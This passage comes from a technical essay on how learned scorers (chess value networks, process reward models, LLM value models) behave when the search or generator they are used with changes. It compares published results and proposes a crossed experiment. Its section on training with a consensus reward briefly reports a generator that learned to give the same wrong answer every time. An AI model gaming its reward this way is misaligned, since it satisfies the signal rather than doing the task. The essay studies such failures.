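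rStar-Math (2025) also runs Monte Carlo tree search, but its scorer learns only which of two steps is better. The training pairs contrast steps that had high average results in the search with steps that had low ones. This avoids fitting noisy averages exactly. The ranking still reflects continuations chosen by that search, and a different search could rank two steps the other way, as with prefixes A and B.

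An earlier system, described in *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), shows how much results can vary with the search. One comparison scores the output of several methods on a scale where higher is better:

| Method | Average score of one output | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 0.39 | 58 |
| Breadth-first search guided by values | −1.30 | 62 |
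| MCTS-α, an AlphaZero-style search | 2.22 | 186 |
| MCTS with complete rollouts | 1.93 | about 800 |

Drawing 50 outputs instead of one didn't raise the average. More computation may explain part of the advantage of the two tree searches, but it can't explain why breadth-first search did worse than plain generation with almost the same amount of computation.

This result could have come from ordinary errors in the values or from a mismatch between the values and the search. A mismatch is possible because these scores are graded, and a search that prunes by average score can drop prefixes that lead to the best results, even when the averages are exact. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could sample many continuations from the prefixes that breadth-first search kept and from those it dropped, then compare the results. If the dropped prefixes had better average results, the value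 model was inaccurate. If their averages were worse but their best results were better, the values were correct for random continuation but not for the search.

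## What happens when the search procedure is changed after training

Developers often use a finished scorer with a different search, a different generator or no search at all. The history of game programs suggests that an evaluation function fitted to one search can leave out whatever that search handles, so it should fail when a new procedure doesn't handle the same things. Six kinds of change test this prediction. A failure alone doesn't confirm it, because ordinary error can also get worse when the procedure changes.

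### Removing the search

An evaluation function that has learned to leave tactics to a search should play much worse without the search, and worse than a function trained to work alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both points in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict how Stockfish would rate each legal move after 50 milliseconds of search. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted value. They compared it in a tournament with the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, used with and without search.

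| Network | Policy alone | Values alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | – | 2,299 | – |

Without search, the two value networks lost 478 and 440 Elo points. The 400 simulations add information that any scorer would lack without them, so these losses alone don't indicate a search artifact. The second prediction is more informative, and it failed. Leela's value network came from a program that searches, yet it beat the transformer built to play without search by 119 points. The comparison is uncontrolled, because Leela's network also receives the earlier moves of the game and has a different design, but a heavy dependence on search should still have put it at a disadvantage.

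Retraining a network for its new use is a more direct test. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski did this in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) with Chessformer, a Leela network described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). They identify two mismatches between Chessformer's original training and play without search. Chessformer learned to predict visit counts, which are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that won't search. A searchless player is also weaker, so it reaches different positions from those in the training games.

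Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps, with a penalty that discouraged it from dropping moves the original network considered promising. The best version gained 16.6 Elo points (±8.3), an expected score of about 52 per cent against the original. They warn that the true gain is probably smaller, because this was the best of many versions. Longer training might achieve more. But the gain is small compared with the 440 points that Leela's value network lost without search, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the missing search computation.

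Retraining also raised accuracy on forced mates in four moves from 77 to 81 per cent. But chess puzzles can be a misleading test of a network's strength. A version trained directly on puzzles solved the most, 96.8 per cent, though it was 258 Elo points weaker than the original.

The clearest search artifact in these studies comes from the transformer's labels. Ruoss and colleagues gave a winning probability of 100 per cent to every position where Stockfish had found a forced mate. That is correct for Stockfish, which can search again on each move and finish the game. But the transformer learns to score a mate in three the same as a mate in five, so it may switch between plans, and it sometimes draws or even loses a won game. If each move carries a 1 per cent risk of a serious mistake, a player who needs 5 more moves keeps the win 95 per cent of the time, while one who takes 50 keeps it 61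 per cent of the time. As a workaround, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent.

These results confirm the prediction that scorers do worse without their search, but a search artifact seems to account for only a small part of the decline in these networks. Neither study switched off quiescence search for an NNUE network trained only on quiet positions, the case where dependence on the search should be strongest.

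### A larger search budget

Weights tuned with a shallow search can still work well with a deeper one, as the results already described show for networks trained on games played by tree search. Braun's chess program was still improving at 125 times the largest search budget used in its training. Results for scorers trained without search are mixed. Some did worse as the search grew, mainly because a larger search selected more of their errors.

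A value model for language models also stayed useful as the search budget grew. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it to guide a beam search over blocks of text, and accuracy was still rising at the largest budgets they tried. The best block size and number of continuations per partial answer were the same at every budget they tested, so settings tuned with a small budget may carry over to a larger one, at least for this model.

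### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

AlphaGo's developers found that their search worked better with the policy that was weaker on its own. If reward models behave similarly, the best one for choosing among answers may not be the best for training a generator.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both roles. The benchmark mostly asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. For best-of-n, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same 8-billion-parameter generator, on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-n results.

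They then used 17 reward models to train that generator with PPO. The reward models that suited the training setup gave similar results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were significantly worse when the reward model had started from a different line of models than the generator or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

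Both uses began with the same generator, so the difference probably comes from what training does with the scores. Reinforcement learning may change the generator until it writes answers unlike those the reward model can judge well. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They advise developers to train their own reward model with a good model's recipe instead of reusing the finished model.

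Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. Suppose a generator gives the better of two answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), and the reward model scores that answer higher by d. The gradient of the average reward is

p(1 − p)d,

and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)d². Reducing d from 1 to 0.01 makes the gradient a hundred times smaller. Best-of-n would still make exactly the same choices.

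Rescaling the scores would fix this two-answer case. It doesn't help if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the generator is likely to write, and saves its large differences for answers that hardly ever appear. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(variance of the reward)^{−1/3}.

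A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this minimum ten times larger.

Their experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter generator and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. Another reward model, which ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, improved the generator much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the generator's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of these imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

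Majority voting can fail in a similar way when it is used for training instead of selection. *ScalePRM* (2025) rewarded a generator for agreeing with the consensus of 16 solutions. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

The prediction holds for the change from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, but none of these failures needs a search artifact to explain it. The accurate reward model failed because reinforcement learning uses the size of score differences, which best-of-n ignores. The consensus reward failed because training changed the answers that determined the consensus.

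### From finished answers to searches over partial ones

A scorer trained on finished answers might be expected to guide a search badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' results are a useful test of this because they used four scorers both to weight votes among finished answers and to guide a search that ended with the same kind of vote. The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a budget of 256 generations, and the tasks came from four mathematics competitions.

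| Scorer | Voting only | Search, then voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their value model | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Reward model trained on the same dataset | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |

The value model was best at both jobs. The reward model had learned only to compare complete answers, but it apparently helped guide the search too. The two PRMs gained almost nothing from search, even though they were trained on single steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning was too unlike the solutions these PRMs had learned from. Search brought no comparable benefit when the system returned the highest-scoring answer instead of taking a final vote.

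Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, found that the best procedure depends on the PRM. They tested several PRMs with Llama and Qwen generators. With Math-Shepherd's PRM and two from the RLHFlow project, best-of-n usually beat search, and search could do worse than a majority vote. With PRMs from Skywork and Qwen, search did better. They attribute this to an unreliable PRM doing more damage when it is used to choose every step.

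The final selection rule can also change how good a PRM appears. On a 500-problem set, Liu, Gao and colleagues got 83.0 per cent with a Skywork PRM by choosing the answer whose lowest step score was highest, but 86.8 per cent from a majority vote that ignored the PRM. Qwen's PRM scored between 87.4 and 87.8 per cent under every rule. The researchers attribute its stability to cleaner training labels, which would mean that the two PRMs differ in ordinary error.

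Some developers have given up on PRMs for long reasoning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning on final answers, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues quote its 2025 paper as saying that "it is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". Later work suggests that this practical objection isn't decisive. In *ScalePRM*, a generator trained with a PRM that explains its judgements averaged 41.1 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for training on correct final answers.

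The evidence is mixed on the effect of switching from choosing among finished answers to searching over partial ones. The same scorer can help in one procedure and do harm in another, but its accuracy on the generator's solutions explains this at least as well as the procedure used in its training.

### A new generator

A value model trained on one player's games is likely to misjudge a stronger player's chances, and to make larger errors in positions the first player never reached. Developers can avoid this by training a PRM on solutions from the generator they plan to use. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) even used the same prompt to produce the PRM's training data and to run the search. Many later systems, however, use a PRM trained on another model's solutions.

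The two RLHFlow PRMs show what a scorer can pick up from the generator that produced its training data. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on solutions by a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek solutions were longer, averaging 333 tokens compared with 237. When Liu, Gao and colleagues used each PRM to guide the same generator on the same budget, the generator produced nearly twice as much text with the DeepSeek-trained PRM. In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short, wrong solutions. The two datasets may differ in other ways, but this looks very much like a length preference learned from the training data.

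A PRM can work well with a generator from a different model family, as the Skywork and Qwen PRMs did with a Llama generator. A 7-billion-parameter PRM could also guide a 72-billion-parameter generator. The best wrapper depended on the generator's size, as small generators benefited more from search and large ones did better with best-of-n.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a value model to predict whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model would finish a solution correctly, then used it unchanged with larger models from the same family. This gives a clearer measure of what happens as the generator gets stronger.

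| Generator | Generations | Majority vote | Value-guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

With the largest generator, a 14-billion-parameter model, search scored 59.6 per cent on one of the four competitions, compared with 67.0 per cent for voting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this model's reasoning had become unfamiliar to the value model. But search may also have had less room to help because the budget was a quarter of the size and the generator was stronger.

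Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the lost gain, because their training data included openings written by the 14-billion-parameter model. But the smallest model wrote all the continuations, so the labels measured its chances of success rather than the larger model's. Sampling continuations of the same openings from both models would show how much of the lost gain comes from this difference.

A generator can also change during training while its value model stays the same. In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze the value model from Wang, Zhou and colleagues and used it to search for better solutions during reinforcement learning. For each problem, the generator wrote three solutions directly and three with the search, then learned from all six. After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter generator tested without search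 averaged 40.0 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 36.8 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 1.7-billion-parameter generator averaged 27.8 per cent, compared with 25.3. Each result comes from a single training run, and the method took about three times as much computing time on the larger model.

Late in training, the frozen value model was only a weak guide. On 35 held-out problems, its ranking of candidate continuations had a correlation of 0.24 for the smaller generator and 0.15 for the larger one, where the margin of error included zero. Choosing its top candidate did not improve the larger generator's results on average. Liu, Wu and colleagues report this test only for late checkpoints, so it does not show whether the value model got worse as the generator improved or was weak from the start.

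They also prove a bound on how much harm such a value model can do. If its estimates are within ε of the current generator's true success rates, searching at K points lowers the overall success rate by at most 2Kε. With their 10 search points, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. Because ε includes any change in the true success rates as the generator improves, keeping the value model frozen can weaken the guarantee even if its original estimates were perfect.

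Razin and colleagues found a related effect when training generators with reward models. A reward model may give different scores to one generator's likely answers but nearly the same score to all of another's. When they trained several generators with four public reward models, the best reward model was not the same for every generator.

The studies partly confirm the prediction. Scorers often remain useful with a new generator, but the benefit can shrink. The studies don't separate how much of this loss comes from outdated values and how much from errors on unfamiliar text.

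### A new place to stop

The closest counterpart to removing quiescence search would be using a PRM trained on completed steps to score unfinished ones. It might rate a calculation highly just before the line that exposes a mistake.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied how many tokens the search generates before it scores the candidates. They tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on one competition, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets. Responses averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the search made roughly three selections per response with 4,096-token blocks and about 700 with 16-token blocks. Shorter blocks give the search many more chances to discard a good candidate, and candidates that differ by only 16 tokens are hard to tell apart.

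This doesn't test the quiescence prediction, because the value model was trained to score a continuation after every token rather than at a usual stopping point that the new search could change. The same training may explain why it also worked for Liu, Wu and colleagues, who usually ended a chunk at a blank line. They limited solutions to 3,584 tokens during training, so a whole solution was shorter than one of the best blocks in the earlier study.

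PRMs with fixed step boundaries may be less flexible. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says that PRMs transfer less well than models that score final answers, partly because steps must be defined differently in each subject. Wei and colleagues note that smaller steps also make a tree search require more computation, because the tree has more branches. Neither point shows what happens when a trained PRM has to score an incomplete step.

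The length limit on a response can also create a search artifact. Wang, Zhou and colleagues labelled each continuation as correct, incorrect or unfinished at the limit, and used the predicted probability of "correct" as the value. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for correct, 0.2 for incorrect and 0.5 for unfinished. The value is 0.3, but 60 per cent of the continuations that finish are correct. If a developer later raises the limit, some of the unfinished solutions will succeed and 0.3 will be too low. The value model would be biased against long solutions, and collecting more data under the old limit wouldn't correct this. They found that search shortened responses by about 12 per cent, which is consistent with such a bias but could also mean that search avoided unproductive reasoning.

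None of these experiments tests the quiescence prediction that a search will postpone visible errors past the point being scored, so it remains untested for PRMs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which the search chose blocks at random and used the value model only for the final vote, and it was less accurate than the normal search. A first test would compare how scores changed after each block in the two versions. If the search postpones errors, scores should fall more after the blocks it selected. Some fall is expected anyway, because the search favours blocks whose scores are too high by chance. A second scorer with independent errors could remove much of that effect. If it also scored the selected blocks highly at first and poorly a few steps later, postponement would be the better explanation.

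### The crossed experiment

To isolate a search artifact, researchers can train one scorer under wrapper X and another under wrapper Y, then test each under both. The two scorers should have the same network, training prefixes and number of sampled continuations. Write S(X,Y) for the performance of a scorer trained under X and used under Y. The benefit of matching training to use is

I = [S(X,X) + S(Y,Y)] − [S(X,Y) + S(Y,X)].

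If one scorer is better by the same amount under both wrappers, its advantage cancels. The advantage of a wrapper that helps both scorers equally also cancels.

The earlier choice between prefixes A and B is an example of an artifact. A scorer trained on single continuations scores A higher, while one trained on the best of four scores B higher.

| Training labels | Used with one continuation | Used with the best of four |
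|---|---|---|
| Single continuations | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best of four | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Here I = (0.60 + 0.76) − (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.46, and neither scorer makes any ordinary error.

Noise can also make I positive. Suppose the second scorer were instead trained on single continuations, but was so noisy that it picked B by mistake 30 per cent of the time. It would earn 0.51 with one continuation and 0.65 with the best of four, because B is the better choice with the best of four. I would then be 0.14 without any artifact. Repeating the experiment with more training data would distinguish the two causes, since the effect of noise should shrink and the artifact should remain. Researchers could also sample many continuations under each wrapper to estimate both correct values, then check which one each scorer's predictions are closer to.

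Matched data would be easy to collect, because the same four continuations can supply both labels. With graded rewards, their average reward is a label for single-sample use, and their maximum is a label for best-of-4. The maximum is often noisier, so the check for noise still matters. Right-or-wrong rewards are less suitable, because both labels rank prefixes in the same order.

Razin and colleagues used a similar design, but varied the source of the answers instead of the search procedure. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, then measured how often each reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly.

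| Share of training prompts with the generator's own answers | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The top and bottom rows give I = 20.5 percentage points, a large benefit from matching. But each answer here has the same true reward in every test, so the benefit is a difference in ordinary error, which arises because reward models learn most about the kind of answers they trained on.

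Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a value model and a reward model on the same dataset, which allows another partial test. If we match the value model with search and the reward model with voting, I = (45.7 + 40.6) − (43.2 + 42.3) = 0.8 points. That is too small to distinguish from the variation in their results, and the two models differ in their training objective, not in the search that produced their data.

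Other studies lack one part of the design. Hoki and Kaneko trained shogi piece values with one-ply and two-ply searches but compared them only in play with deeper searches. Miłosz and colleagues retrained Chessformer for searchless play but didn't test whether it then played worse with search. Balashankar and colleagues found the expected crossed pattern, with different reward transformations suiting best-of-2 and best-of-4, but they trained generators and chose the transformations themselves.

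### Mixing procedures during training

If a scorer fails because it has seen too few of the states that a new procedure reaches, training it on a mixture should help. Razin and colleagues' results support this. Replacing a quarter of the generator's own answers with the dataset's lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on the generator's answers and raised it by 10.2 points on the others.

There is less evidence about mixing search procedures. KataGo gained from mixing large and small search budgets, but mainly because this let it play more training games. Braun dropped a similar mixture in chess. Liu, Wu and colleagues mixed direct solutions with ones found by search, but did not test the effect of mixing separately.

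Mixing labels from two sampling procedures cannot remove an artifact when the same prefix has a different correct value under each. If half the labels for prefix B come from single continuations and half from the best of four, a scorer trained to minimise squared error learns the average, 0.53. It then ranks B below A, which scores 0.6, under both procedures, and this ranking is still wrong for best-of-4.

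The correct score depends on which wrapper will use it. Developers could give the scorer the number of draws as an extra input, so that it can return 0.3 or 0.76 for B depending on that number. They could also train it to predict the whole distribution of rewards from a prefix instead of a single value. For normally distributed rewards, the mean μ and standard deviation σ are enough, since the earlier formula V_N = μ + σE(N) gives the value for any number of draws.
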